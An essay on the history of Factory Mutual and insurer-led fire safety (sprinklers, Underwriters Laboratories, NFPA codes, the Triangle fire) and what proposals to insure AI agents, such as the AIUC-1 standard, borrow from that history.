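# Factory Mutual and insurer-led fire engineering as a model for AI safety standards

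## What was Factory Mutual, and did it prevent fires?

Factory Mutual was a group of American fire insurance companies owned by the factory owners they insured. The companies admitted only well-protected factories and sent inspectors to make sure they stayed that way. The group began in Providence, Rhode Island, in 1835 with a single company for textile mills, grew to forty-two companies at its peak, and survives as the commercial property insurer FM. Some people who want insurers to set AI safety standards cite fire insurance as the case where private insurers made an industry safer. Factory Mutual's members did have few serious fires, but whether this supports the argument depends first on whether the group prevented fires or just admitted owners who would have had few anyway.

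A premium is the price a policyholder pays for insurance, which fire insurers usually quoted per $100 of insured value. Investors own a stock insurer and keep whatever premiums remain after losses and expenses, whereas in a mutual insurer the policyholders are the owners and the surplus belongs to them. Every insurer faces moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. An insurer's record can also reflect a selection effect, because a company that rejects careless applicants will report few fires even if its inspectors never prevent one.

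### A refused discount

Zachariah Allen built a woolen mill near Providence in 1822. A short biography, *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, lists its fire protections: a rotary fire pump, copper-riveted hose, central heating in place of stoves among the machines, heavy beams under thick plank floors, and shingles set in mortar. He also built a fire wall around the picker room, where machines opened and cleaned the raw fiber and mill fires commonly started.

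Allen asked his insurer for a lower premium because of his fire wall, and the insurer refused. According to Small State Big History, a Rhode Island history site, insurers customarily used the premiums from good risks to cover the losses on bad ones. They also had few ways to work out how much a fire wall should reduce a premium. The historian Dalit Baranoff writes that agents set rates from their own knowledge of a place until the 1880s, when local boards began to inspect property and charge owners for defects such as missing fire doors.

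So in 1835 Allen and other mill owners formed the Manufacturers' Mutual Fire Insurance Company. The fullest inside account of what followed is Edward Atkinson's *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900). Atkinson joined the board of a sister company in 1865 and became its president in 1878. As he understood it, the early mutuals charged three-quarters of the rates on a stock company's schedule.

A single fire can exhaust the funds of a small pool of mills. Allen founded a second company, the Rhode Island Mutual, in 1848, and manufacturers in Boston formed a third, the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, in 1850. Each of the two Providence companies would then risk no more than $15,000 on a single mill, and the Boston company no more than $30,000, so the owner of a large mill had to spread his insurance over several of them. The Boston company collected $33,320 in cash on the policies it issued in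 1850 and 1851, and one total loss at its limit would have used up nine-tenths of that. If losses ran over, it could assess its members, who had signed notes promising up to five times their premium. By 1878 the largest policy was $80,000 against premium income of $366,000, a much safer ratio, and Atkinson reported that none of the companies had made an assessment since 1850.

### How the system worked

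Factory Mutual's first step was to choose which owners to insure. In the early years, Allen and his neighbors knew which local owners shared their views about fire, according to *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*, a note from the Hagley library on an old insurance map. The group kept some of this selectiveness after it expanded beyond Rhode Island. Atkinson thought a mutual had to be as sure of the men in charge as of the building. He would not insure buildings in crowded city districts, where an owner had no control over a dangerous neighbor, or works that burned gasoline vapor for light.

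Until 1878, inspection was casual. A president or secretary looked at each mill about once a year, usually a few weeks before its policy expired, and the companies relied on two men's memories for most of what they knew. Atkinson replaced this with quarterly inspections that the companies paid for jointly. To check the inspectors' judgment, he and the chief inspector, William B. Whiting, each graded every insured mill on a five-point scale and then compared lists. They differed by two points on one mill and by one point on fewer than ten, and agreed on the rest. Draftsmen also drew plans of each plant for underwriters who never saw the site. The Henry Ford's guide to the 1835 company's archive, *Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company Records*, describes plans with brick colored red, wood frame yellow and iron blue-gray, and with the machinery and number of workers marked in each area.

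Inspectors' findings mattered because the companies could make renewal conditional on the owner extending his sprinklers, raise his rate until he rebuilt, or cancel his policy.

The group also studied its fires, and Atkinson's account of this work is his most convincing. When he tabulated the causes of past losses, broken lanterns stood out. He examined the lanterns used in mills and found none that were safe, so he worked with a manufacturer for five years to design one. He also investigated lubricating oil after a fire from an overheated bearing jumped from loom to loom down a 200-foot weaving room, passing over many of them. He suspected that vapor from the oil had carried the fire. A test found that the oil lost 24 percent of its weight or volume in ten hours at 140 degrees, a temperature that bearings often reached. He then gathered samples and figures from nearly a hundred cotton mills.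 Among 55 making similar cloth, the price of oil ranged from 29 cents to $1.05 a gallon, with no visible relation between the price a mill paid and the amount it used. Only one safe, well-distilled mineral oil was on the market. He told the makers of the other oils that he would warn every member against them. They threatened to sue, then changed their methods. A year later he tried to buy some of the bad oil for experiments and could not find any. Several members told him that they had saved more on lubricants in two years than they had spent on insurance.

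By 1900 the companies had a laboratory in Boston whose staff had no outside interest in the products they tested. In one experiment that year, the staff left matches with caged rats and found that rats do start fires by gnawing them. The companies sent members circulars with the results of such work and accounts of large fires. After a fire destroyed about a third of Salem, Massachusetts, in June 1914, along with a member's cotton mills, the inspection department reprinted its internal report, Smith's *Salem Conflagration and Destruction of the Mills of Naumkeag Steam Cotton Co*, for all members.

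The last step was the refund. In an invented example, a mill insured for $100,000 pays $1,000 at the start of the year. Its share of the group's losses is $200 and its share of expenses is $100, so it gets $700 back and the insurance costs it $300. If fires across the membership fall by half, the mill's share of losses drops to $100. Expenses stay the same because the group still has to pay its inspectors, so the refund rises to $800 and the insurance costs $200, a third less. With a stock insurer, the extra $100 would go to the shareholders, at least until competition forced rates down.

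The refund is a weaker incentive for each mill than it looks, though. If only one of a hundred equal members halves its expected losses, it saves the pool $100 a year and gets back $1. The refund gave the members as a group a reason to want fewer fires, but each mill did its part because of the inspector, the prospect of losing its policy, and the cost of lost business, which the policy did not cover. Atkinson noted that a stopped mill often lost more from the interruption of business than from the damage itself.

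### Heavy timber, fire doors and sprinklers

The engineers aimed for "slow-burning" mills rather than fireproof ones. They replaced light joists and thin boards with a few large timbers and thick planks that would hold long enough for people to put the fire out. Atkinson claimed that in the buildings under his supervision, no fire had ever burned through the plank floor of a working department from one story to the next. Fires that spread vertically went through belt holes, stairways and elevator shafts, so the engineers began enclosing those. Iron fire doors had warped in real fires and let the flames through, so the companies came to prefer wooden doors encased in tin, with a fusible link that melted in a fire and let the door close by itself. John R. Freeman, an engineer they hired in 1886, established approved types of hose and persuaded pump makers to adopt a common standard.

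Allen's 1822 mill almost certainly had no sprinklers, although Small State Big History says it had a "sprinkler system" and Hagley counts his mills among the first in the country to have one. Perforated pipes, the ancestor of the sprinkler, first came into use in the United States in about 1852, according to Dana's *Automatic Sprinkler Protection* (1919), and the biography's list of Allen's protections does not include sprinklers.

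Early sprinklers were perforated pipes that had to be turned on by hand, unlike modern sprinklers. The pipes ran along the ceiling and stayed dry until someone noticed a fire and opened a valve, which soaked the entire floor. Their weak point was that they relied on a person to operate them. At the Sagamore mill in Fall River in 1884, the fire reached the tower where the valves were before anyone could turn them. At the Flint mill in the same city two years earlier, people opened the pipes on three floors at once, the water supply could not keep up, and the mill burned with a loss of about $569,000.

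Each head of an automatic sprinkler has its own valve, held shut by solder that melts at around 160 degrees Fahrenheit, so only the heads near the fire open, and nobody has to be there to open them. Henry S. Parmelee, who owned a piano factory in New Haven, took out his first sprinkler patent in August 1874. Dana believed that this version was never used in practice, but simpler designs followed quickly, and contractors eventually installed some 200,000 Parmelee heads, mostly in New England mills.

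*Our history*, FM's own account, says the Factory Mutuals championed the sprinkler when it appeared in 1874. But by Atkinson's account, sprinklers had still received little or no attention in 1878. A few manufacturers had installed them on their own initiative, and he drew on their experience when he began to press for sprinklers in 1880. Some of his fellow insurers were skeptical and two flatly opposed him. He told them that mills were growing so large and machines so fast that the mutual system would break down without sprinklers, and that they must become a condition of insurance whatever the cost. C. J. H. Woodbury, later a vice-president of the Boston company, tested the available sprinkler heads and reported in 1884; Dana was still quoting the report thirty years later. More than half of the mills had sprinklers within ten years of the start and practically all within twenty.

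The stock companies were slower. A committee of their national board praised the device in 1875, but the board then did nothing for about ten years. Dana gives the mutuals much of the credit for early development, and his view is somewhat more credible because the bureau he managed had helped win over the stock companies. He thought insurers' rebates did more than anything else to spread sprinklers.

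### The loss record

The best figures come from the Boston company. Its first members paid about $1.00 per $100 of insurance, three-quarters of the stock rate, so a stock company would have charged about $1.33. In 1878 the figure was still about 85 cents, while losses over the company's first fifty years averaged 16.5 cents per $100. The 1,927 fires in those years cost $4.02 million in all. About 130 fires of $5,000 or more accounted for over four-fifths of that total, so the company's business was mainly to stop a small number of fires from becoming large.

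Insurers in general appear to have been losing roughly 45 cents per $100 of insured property at the end of the century, between two and three times the Boston company's average. Atkinson put American fire premiums at $132 million in 1899 and said that losses had taken 60 percent of premiums in 1882. Baranoff gives the value of insured property as nearly $12 billion in 1889 and $20 billion fifteen years later. The estimate is rough because it mixes sources and years, and it covers shops, houses and churches as well as factories.

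The comparison is also between different kinds of places. Fires in Chicago in 1871 and Boston in 1872 bankrupted 100 insurers, by Baranoff's count, and Chicago policyholders recovered only about 40 percent of what they were owed. The factory mutuals survived both fires, but they had largely avoided insuring property in the districts that burned.

The evidence on sprinklers is more direct. Atkinson reviewed the large losses and judged which of them automatic sprinklers would have stopped. He concluded that if every member were fully protected, the group could expect average losses of 10 cents or less, compared with the historical 16.5. But he had made sprinklers compulsory himself, and his forecast rests on his opinion of past fires. Frederick C. Moore, an engineer with a stock company, had less of a stake in the answer. Writing in *Yale Readings in Insurance* (1909), he reported on 8,942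 fires in sprinklered buildings over more than twelve years. Sprinklers put out 5,791 of them unaided and were practically useless in 483, or about one in twenty. In roughly four-fifths of the fires, no more than twelve sprinkler heads opened. However, Moore's count includes no matching set of buildings without sprinklers. The National Fire Protection Association's *U.S. Experience With Sprinklers* (2005), which is not specific to Factory Mutual, does make that comparison. It found that the average property loss per fire was one-half to two-thirds lower where sprinklers were present, though buildings with sprinklers probably differ from those without them in other ways too.

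Individual mill owners gained much more from the lower premiums that fire protection earned them than from the fire losses it prevented. Atkinson put the cost of sprinklers at about 1 percent of the value of the property, or $1,000 for a $100,000 mill. If they cut losses by the 6.5 cents per $100 that he expected, they would save $65 a year and recover their cost in about fifteen years. This understates the benefit, since many of the mills in his fifty-year average already had sprinklers. Moore said that owners commonly recovered the cost of a full set of protections in four or five years through lower premiums.

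This equipment depended on the people operating it. In January 1907 a fire wrecked the No. 1 mill of the Cocheco Manufacturing Company in Dover, New Hampshire, and killed four people. The mill had sprinklers throughout, and the mutuals' inspectors had repeatedly rated it "Excellent." Fish (1907), in *Report on the Cocheco Mill Fire*, told an audience of cotton manufacturers that a sprinkler head on the fourth floor went off shortly after work began, and the overseer followed instructions and had the valve shut, which cut off the sprinklers in a third of the mill. Within perhaps five minutes a fire broke out on the floor below, where the workers fought it with buckets and wondered why the sprinklers did nothing. By the time someone reopened the valve, so many heads had melted that the water pressure collapsed. Moore attributed nearly a quarter of recorded sprinkler failures to somebody having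 shut off the water. Fish did not blame the inspectors, whose visits he thought were all that kept many owners from indifference. But inspectors who came four times a year could not monitor how overseers used the valves from day to day.

### How much was selection?

Some of the mutuals' good record certainly came from dropping or refusing poor risks. When Atkinson became president, he first got rid of poor risks, and during 1878 and 1879 he canceled a large amount of insurance on mills that he could not bring up to standard. He mentions one large property, with factory buildings of eight or nine stories, that the company dropped as soon as it could. The worst of the buildings burned down soon afterward. Dropping the property improved the mutuals' record but did not prevent the fire, and the loss fell on the owner or another insurer. The same is true of the crowded warehouses and gasoline-lit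 workshops that the group declined to insure.

But selection does not easily explain what happened inside the membership. The early mutuals thought picker rooms too dangerous to insure. Owners then protected them far more heavily than the rest of the mill, and when Atkinson later compared losses with values, the picker buildings had lost less relative to their value than the main mills. Both had the same owners and management, so a preference for careful owners cannot account for the difference. Paper mills had losses far above the average, but instead of dropping them, the company raised their rates and pressed the owners to rebuild. In the ten years before 1900, it did not have a single paper-mill loss above $5,000. Large losses from lanterns and hot bearings also nearly disappeared after the investigations, though better lamps and electric light would have brought some of that about anyway.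 All of these cases come from Atkinson's account of his own life's work, but they are specific, and they all suggest that prevention reduced losses.

A proper test would compare mills that differed only in what the group had made them do. The slow spread of sprinklers offers the best chance to do this. Between 1880 and 1900, some member mills had sprinklers and others were still waiting for them, but all had the same inspectors and admission rules, so comparing the two sets' losses per $100 each year would come close to isolating the effect of the equipment. One could also track how the mills canceled in 1878 and 1879 fared under other insurers, compare applicants who barely passed inspection with those who barely failed, or compare each mill's losses before and after it joined. Atkinson's published figures don't allow any of these comparisons.

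The admission rule also helped prevent fires. An owner who installed a pump and sprinklers to qualify for cheap insurance would count in any table as a good risk whom the group had selected, but he had become a good risk because the group was selective. It may therefore be impossible to separate selection cleanly from prevention. The evidence supports the claim that the group's engineering prevented some fires and kept others small, but comparing its losses with those of other insurers can't establish by how much, because part of the difference came from choosing whom and where to insure.

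### From Factory Mutual to FM

The companies multiplied for decades and then consolidated. According to FM, the forty-two had become three by 1987, and those three merged in 1999 (1998 according to the Hagley note). The merged company traded as FM Global and now calls itself FM. It is still a mutual and still describes the properties it wants to insure as "highly protected risks," meaning those whose construction, sprinklers and upkeep meet its engineering requirements. FM says on its history page that prevention and inspection brought "dramatically fewer losses," but it gives no figures.

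FM's clients are now multinational companies rather than textile mills, and its engineers work on floods, explosions and equipment failure as well as fire. According to FM's *Our organization*, the company has nearly 2,000 engineers, and one in four Fortune 500 companies is a client. It also runs a 1,600-acre research campus and a business that tests and certifies other firms' products. FM still inspects its clients' properties. Clancy (2014), in *How commercial insurer FM Global uses data science to reduce client risk*, described engineers collecting up to 500 photographs, notes and measurements at each of more than 60,000 sites. Clients could use this information to see how their buildings ranked against one another and against their industry. Owners who made the recommended improvements could get better rates, which is what Allen had asked his insurer for.

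## How did insurers' rules become fire codes?

Factory Mutual could make rules only for the mills it insured, but a city can adopt a fire code as law and apply it to every building. The early American codes came largely from the mutuals' competitors, the stock insurers. During the 1880s and 1890s, the stock insurers agreed on common rules, paid for a laboratory to test products, and began to write model codes, which are safety rules that become binding only when a government adopts them. The rule for installing sprinklers went through all of these stages.

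### One rule for sprinklers

The mutuals had installation rules before most mills had automatic sprinklers. In 1880, Dana records, the Boston Manufacturers Mutual gave its members a rule for perforated pipes. The total area of the holes should not exceed half the area of the pipe that fed them if the water came from a reservoir, or about two-thirds if it came from a pump. With too many holes, too little water would have reached the far end of the line. Once the mutuals made sprinklers a condition of insurance, an owner who ignored such advice risked losing his policy.

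The stock companies' rules came later and from several places at once. In 1886 the New England Insurance Exchange, which set their rates in the region, appointed a committee to write requirements, approve devices and fix rates. The committee's chairman, Uberto C. Crosby, could therefore offer owners lower rates for following its rules. Boards elsewhere ran their own tests and approved different devices. By the mid-1890s nine sprinkler standards were in use within 100 miles of Boston, according to the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which grew out of the effort to reconcile them. Large buildings usually had many insurers, so a sprinkler system could meet one insurer's standard but not another's.

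Insurers and engineers met in Boston in 1895 to agree on a single set of sprinkler rules. *Report of Committee on Automatic Sprinkler Protection*, by Crosby, Anderson and colleagues, covered the pipes and the spacing of the sprinkler heads, and a conference in New York adopted it on March 18 and 19, 1896. The NFPA was founded that November, and the sprinkler rules became its first standard, now called NFPA 13.

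Six men signed the report. Crosby came from the stock companies, and Frederick Grinnell ran a company that made and installed sprinklers, so he had a direct interest in what the rule required. John R. Freeman, Factory Mutual's engineer, did not sign it, and it is uncertain whether he spoke for the mutuals in Boston the year before.

The mutuals' experience did reach the committee through another member, William H. Stratton. According to a 1904 tribute reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 30* (2011), Stratton helped install Parmelee's sprinklers in New Haven in 1874 and became a chief inspector for the New England mutuals in 1888. In 1895 he moved to the Factory Insurance Association, which stock companies had formed to compete with the mutuals for factory business. He was working there when he helped write the national rule, and he chaired the NFPA's executive committee from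 1897 until he died in 1903.

Electrical rules took a similar path. Five sets were in use by the end of 1895, according to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *Growth, challenges, and milestones* (2024). On the same two days in March 1896, also in New York, insurers and electrical companies held the first meeting of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules to agree on one code. They published it in 1897. The NFPA, which was closed to people outside the insurance industry until 1904, took over the code in 1911.

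### Who tested the products

Even a well-piped sprinkler system fails if its heads stay shut in a fire, so insurers also had to decide which products to trust. The factory mutuals had been testing sprinklers since the 1880s and kept their own list of approved ones. The stock insurers came to rely on Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began with electrical testing.

*Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025) traces UL to the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where miles of electrical wiring made insurers consider refusing cover. They hired a young electrical engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the wiring. Two insurance associations funded a laboratory for him in 1894, and the following year his staff of three completed seventy-five tests on a budget of $3,000. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the stock companies' national trade association, became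 UL's main financial supporter after 1901, the year UL took over nearly all of the stock companies' sprinkler testing. By 1916 UL's budget was $300,000. Manufacturers paid UL to inspect and certify their goods because buyers trusted the label.

Insurers no longer fund UL, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents that treats UL as a precedent. But UL's tests still have legal force indirectly, because codes require certain products, including sprinklers, to be listed by an approved testing organization such as UL. A manufacturer can legally make an unlisted sprinkler, but a builder who installs it where the code requires a listed one violates the code.

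Factory Mutual kept its own system, and FM still approves products and publishes its engineering rules as data sheets. One of these covers sprinkler installation, as NFPA 13 does. A data sheet binds an FM client through the insurance policy, much as the mutuals' rules bound mill owners in the 1880s. Factory Mutual contributed to the public codes mainly indirectly, through the experience with sprinklers that its engineers had already built up over years in mills.

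### Why competing insurers cooperated

Stock insurers had a practical reason to share rules, because they already insured the same buildings. Baranoff writes that a company rarely insured one property for more than $10,000, and that twenty or more firms might each insure $1,000 or $2,000 of a single commercial building. If one of twenty equal insurers paid an engineer to make the building safer, the other nineteen would get most of the benefit, so it made more sense to pay for the engineer jointly.

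Insurers also wanted to fix prices. *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (Brearley, 1916) begins the National Board's history with a motion in April 1866 about uniform rates and commissions. The Board's attempts to control rates had collapsed twice by 1877, when it left rates to local boards of agents and turned to fire prevention and statistics. Brearley presents this as self-interest maturing into public service, but he wrote with the Board's cooperation, and its general manager supplied the introduction. Policyholders objected to the price-fixing, and by 1906 nineteen states had outlawed price agreements between insurers. Insurers got around these laws by setting up bureaus that issued "advisory" rates. The safety work and the price-fixing were hard to separate, since the board that inspected a building also set its rate. Fixing prices also let insurers pay for inspectors without worrying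 that a competitor would skip the expense and undercut them.

Citywide fires gave insurers a stronger reason. By Crawford and Goh's figures, fires cost the United States nearly $520 million in 1906, and the San Francisco disaster wiped out all the underwriting profit (premiums minus claims and expenses, before investment income) that insurers had made since 1860. From 1860 to 1907, the industry lost nearly $80 million on underwriting overall.

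The cooperation began before the losses of 1906. The sprinkler rule, UL and the National Board's first model building code all came earlier, as did the great fires in Chicago, Boston and Baltimore. But San Francisco made it very clear why stock insurers needed public law and the factory mutuals mostly didn't. The mutuals could avoid crowded districts, while a stock company that insured a well-built store downtown could have to pay for a fire that began in a shed three blocks away, whose owner might have no insurance. Even in 1890, about 40 percent of the property that burned in the United States was uninsured. A building code could bind uninsured owners, whom insurers could not reach through policy conditions.

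### Getting cities to adopt the rules

The National Board published a model building law in 1891 and a fuller building code in 1905. Many cities adopted the 1905 code, some with changes. NFPA 13 covers how to install sprinklers but not which buildings must have them, so it depended on laws like these to require them. A building code can require sprinklers in large factories, for example, and refer builders to NFPA 13 for the details.

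After the Baltimore fire of 1904, the National Board also sent engineers to inspect cities. By May 1906 they had inspected fifty-five, at a cost of $183,635, and had recommended that each adopt the Board's code and make other changes to its fire protection. Within eighteen months, forty-three of the cities had spent a total of $5 million on fire defenses. St. Louis acted on 55 percent of the recommendations it received within a year. Some of this would probably have happened without the inspectors, because city councils knew about the recent fires in Baltimore and San Francisco.

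The inspections grew into a system of grades. The Fire Underwriters Survey, which grades towns in Canada, traces its methods to the same period and the same series of fires. Engineers score a town's water supply, fire department and other defenses, and insurers use the grade in setting premiums. Suppose a town has $20 million of insured property and a better grade cuts annual premiums by 5 cents per $100 insured. Owners would save $10,000 a year, so the savings alone would cover the cost of a new $100,000 water main in ten years. If the town then let its defenses decay, it could lose the grade, and owners would have reason to complain to the council. Insurers in the United States later also began to grade how well towns enforce their building codes.

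This pressure was limited because an owner gets the benefit of the town's grade whether or not his own building is safe, and a builder may save more by evading the code than he would pay in higher premiums. Cities could also be weak regulators. In 1871, the year before much of its business district burned, Boston set up a bureau to inspect new buildings, but the bureau relied mainly on persuasion, according to NFPA Journal (2021). The city council later met in secret and repealed the ordinance on fire limits, which restrict construction in the densest districts. A speaker at the NFPA's 1916 meeting was still complaining about the repeal, as quoted in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 239* (2013).

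Adoption of the electrical code is still uneven. All fifty states have adopted it, but when the NFPA examined their records while working on the 2017 edition, it found that nearly a third had skipped at least one update in ten years. Many had also removed safety requirements.

### What happened to fires

Fires that destroyed whole districts of American cities became rare in the decades after the San Francisco fire of 1906, which Baranoff attributes to better construction and firefighting. Insurers' codes and inspections contributed to both, but so did better water systems and motorized fire engines. Ordinary fires remained common for a long time. Brearley put the average loss in 1916, twenty years after the sprinkler rule, at $600,000 a day, or about $220 million a year.

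Trout and colleagues give a more recent example, the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the current when it detects sparking from a damaged wire. UL published a standard for these devices in 1996, and the electrical code began to require them in 1999. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the devices could prevent half or more of electrical fires. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

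This is only a correlation, and a fairly weak one. The fall was about 1.4 percent a year. Crawford and Goh report that home fires of all kinds fell from over 750,000 in 1980 to just over 350,000 in 2023, or about 1.8 percent a year. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but electrical fires don't seem to have fallen faster than other fires. The code also applies mainly to new wiring, and most homes standing in 2019 were built before the requirement existed. The device may well prevent fires, but we can't tell how many from the national totals.

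### The Triangle fire

Insurers wrote rules to reduce the losses they had to cover. The International Code Council, which publishes model building codes, describes the purpose of the 1896 sprinkler standard as reducing property loss. The 1911 Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire in New York showed that this purpose left out the safety of the people inside.

On March 25, 1911, a fire on the upper floors of the Asch Building killed 146 workers at the Triangle shirtwaist factory. The journalist Arthur McFarlane investigated the factory's insurance for *Collier's* in 1913, in an article excerpted in We Never Forget's *Hellraisers Journal* (2023). About 600 people worked at least 100 feet above the street, among oil-soaked rags and baskets of muslin. The only exits they could use were one narrow door on each floor and a single fire escape. The city's fire commissioner calculated that it would have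 taken them three hours to get out that way. The building counted as "fireproof" and survived the fire, but it had no sprinklers.

The factory's owners, Isaac Harris and Max Blanck, had spread about $175,000 of insurance over forty-one companies, in addition to a policy with the Royal Insurance Company. Each of the forty-one covered about $4,300 on average, so none had much reason to send an engineer or to argue with a customer about sprinklers. McFarlane argued that insurers felt no duty to inspect a building or remove its dangers, and merely charged a higher rate for a worse risk. They also created a moral hazard by letting owners insure property for more than it was worth, so that a fire could leave the owners better off. *Collier's* was campaigning against the insurers, so its account of their motives may be biased, but the division of the risk among so many companies fits Baranoff's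 description of the trade.

The Royal refused to pay and accused the owners of overstating the value of their goods. The other companies paid. A jury acquitted Harris and Blanck, who eventually collected insurance money equivalent to about $400 for each person killed, according to the writer Jennie Cohen.

Sprinklers would have protected the stock as well as the workers, so an insurer with enough money at stake might have required them. But an insurer of blouses and sewing machines had no financial reason to require unlocked doors or a second staircase. Factory Mutual would probably not have done better, because under its rules in Atkinson's time it would have refused to insure a factory in a crowded city block, and refusing would not have made the workers safer.

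Property owners had also been resisting the city. Three weeks before the fire, Fire Commissioner Rhinelander Waldo ordered sprinklers for some warehouses. The Cry Wolf Project quotes the counsel for a league of property owners calling them a "cumbersome and costly apparatus." After the fire, support grew for a bill to create a fire prevention bureau. Its backers wanted the bureau to have the power to require sprinklers, enforce preventive measures and insist on adequate means of escape, according to a report from that month in Fire Engineering's *Excerpts from Fire and Water Engineering*.

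An insurer could raise an owner's premium or cancel his policy, but the owner could then pay more or find another company. The proposed bureau could give him orders. It could also act for people outside the insurance contract, such as the women at the sewing machines.

The NFPA began working on life safety in 1913, which led to its Building Exits Code, first published in 1927 and now called the Life Safety Code. Insurance engineers were also beginning to see that their own methods were not enough. Dana's textbook, which grew out of lectures to insurance students in 1913, has a chapter on sprinklers as a protection to life, and one of its headings is "Need of legislation."

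Laws needed enforcement too. Architectural Record's *100 Years Later* (2011) points out that the locks on the Triangle factory's exit doors were already illegal. In July 1913, more than 30 people died in a fire at another clothing factory, in Binghamton, New York.

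## What do proposals for AI insurance take from this history?

People who want insurers to set safety standards for AI often cite the history of fire insurance, but they rarely, if ever, mention Factory Mutual. They usually name UL, the NFPA or Benjamin Franklin, and some cite nuclear power or shipping instead. The choice of precedent matters because these institutions did different jobs.

### Which precedents the proposals cite

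The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a San Francisco startup that writes a safety standard for AI systems and sells insurance to companies that meet it. Its founders, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, made the case for this approach in the July 2025 essay *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, written with Cristian Trout, a policy researcher who was consulting for them. The essay begins with the fire mutual that Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which it credits with encouraging brick construction and improving firefighters' equipment. It then discusses UL and the crash-testing institute that car insurers set up in 1959. They conclude that Franklin solved the city's fire crisis through market incentives rather than regulation, but they give no figures for fires in Philadelphia before or after 1752. The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet*, another essay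 that draws lessons for AI from fire, also credits UL, but alongside steam pumps, hydrants, alarms, electric lighting and building codes.

In September 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The paper names the NFPA and UL but not Factory Mutual. Allen writes that fire codes work mainly because owners who ignore them can't get fire insurance. But the Triangle factory had more than forty insurers despite its illegally locked doors.

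Citing Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) and Factory Mutual together obscures their different roles. UL tests products and the NFPA writes codes, but neither pays for fire losses. Factory Mutual's members owned their insurer, paid for its inspectors and shared the losses from hazards the inspectors missed. A proposal modeled on UL still has to explain who will make companies use tested products and who will pay if a test is wrong.

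FM still combines all of this, but it describes its focus as commercial property. Most of the AI proposals are about liability insurance, which pays for harm to other people.

### AIUC and its standard

AIUC argues that standards, audits and insurance reinforce one another. Standards set out what a company must do, auditors check that it has done it, and insurers, who have money at stake, reward the companies that pass. Small AI vendors already buy insurance to reassure large customers, so insurers can require safeguards as a condition of coverage.

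The standard, AIUC-1, first appeared in 2025, and AIUC revises it every quarter. It applies mainly to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight, such as placing orders or changing software. It does not cover the companies that supply the underlying models. To keep its certificate, a company must reach set scores in tests that outside evaluators repeat each quarter, and AIUC insures only certified companies. According to CSIS, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026.

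One of the standard's controls, D001, deals with hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honor at a cost of 812 Canadian dollars. D001 calls for specific safeguards, such as citations that customers can check and a filter that compares answers with source documents. The company must then pass a third-party test of how the system behaves. For an airline, testers might ask the chatbot 1,000 questions about refunds and count the answers that contradict the airline's policy. Trout and colleagues compare this kind of test to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether it has brakes.

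Their July 2026 report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, sets AIUC-1 beside three other standards.

| Standard and publisher | Revised | Certificate | Required test scores | Treatment of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001, International Organization for Standardization | Every few years | Yes | No | No mention; companies define their own checks |
| AI Risk Management Framework, US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Every few years | No | No | Names the risk and recommends safeguards |
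| STAR for AI, Cloud Security Alliance | No known schedule | Yes | No | General rule on checking outputs |
| AIUC-1, AIUC | Quarterly | Yes | Yes | Dedicated controls and third-party tests |

AIUC sells certification against AIUC-1, one of these four standards, and employs the report's lead author. According to the report's disclaimer, three of its 37 authors are AIUC employees, but the author list shows four. The comparison acknowledges that AIUC-1 is rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target." But AIUC-1 does well on quarterly revision and required scores, as expected, because AIUC chose to build those features. The report also predicts that American courts will look to NIST's framework when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, because the framework is free and comes from the government. A certificate alone would almost never settle such a case.

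Test scores would also help set the premium. Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments for system, sector and correlated losses) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

In an invented example, a chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a year and makes a false promise in one of every thousand, at a cost of $800 each time. The expected loss is $80,000. With a 20 percent margin and no other adjustments, the premium is $100,000. A filter that halves the number of false promises would cut it to $50,000, which gives the company a reason to install one. But the probability in this formula comes from a simulation. Moore could judge sprinklers by their performance in nearly 9,000 real fires, whereas AI insurers will have to rely on their tests until enough claims come in.

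The report's next step borrows from the schedules that insurers use to grade American towns. The current fire schedule descends from one that the National Board issued in 1915, and it scores a town's fire defenses from 0 to 105.5. A companion schedule uses over 1,200 data points to grade how well a town adopts and enforces building codes. Trout and colleagues imagine a similar score for each AI agent, based on its safeguards, monitoring, test results and management. As evidence that the schedules work, they cite a finding that updated building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. That finding supports the codes, but it doesn't show whether the grades led any town to adopt them.

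The proposals recommend a routine closer to Factory Mutual's than to UL's. An auditor would examine the company in depth once a year, and testers would return every quarter, as Atkinson's inspectors did. Companies would get time to fix the problems the auditor found, with help from the insurer. Those that didn't fix them would pay higher premiums or lose their policy.

### Mutuals for AI companies

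AIUC's customers buy insurance from a startup, whereas the mills owned their insurer. Trout and colleagues propose a mutual, but only for catastrophes and only for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies would own a nonprofit insurer modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by nuclear utilities. They would cover one another's largest losses, so they would have reason to watch one another. The insurer would also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone. The government would pay for losses above some level.

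A mutual with five equal members would give each a stronger incentive to reduce losses than the mills had. A member that cut its expected losses by $100 would get $20 back, compared with $1 in a pool of a hundred.

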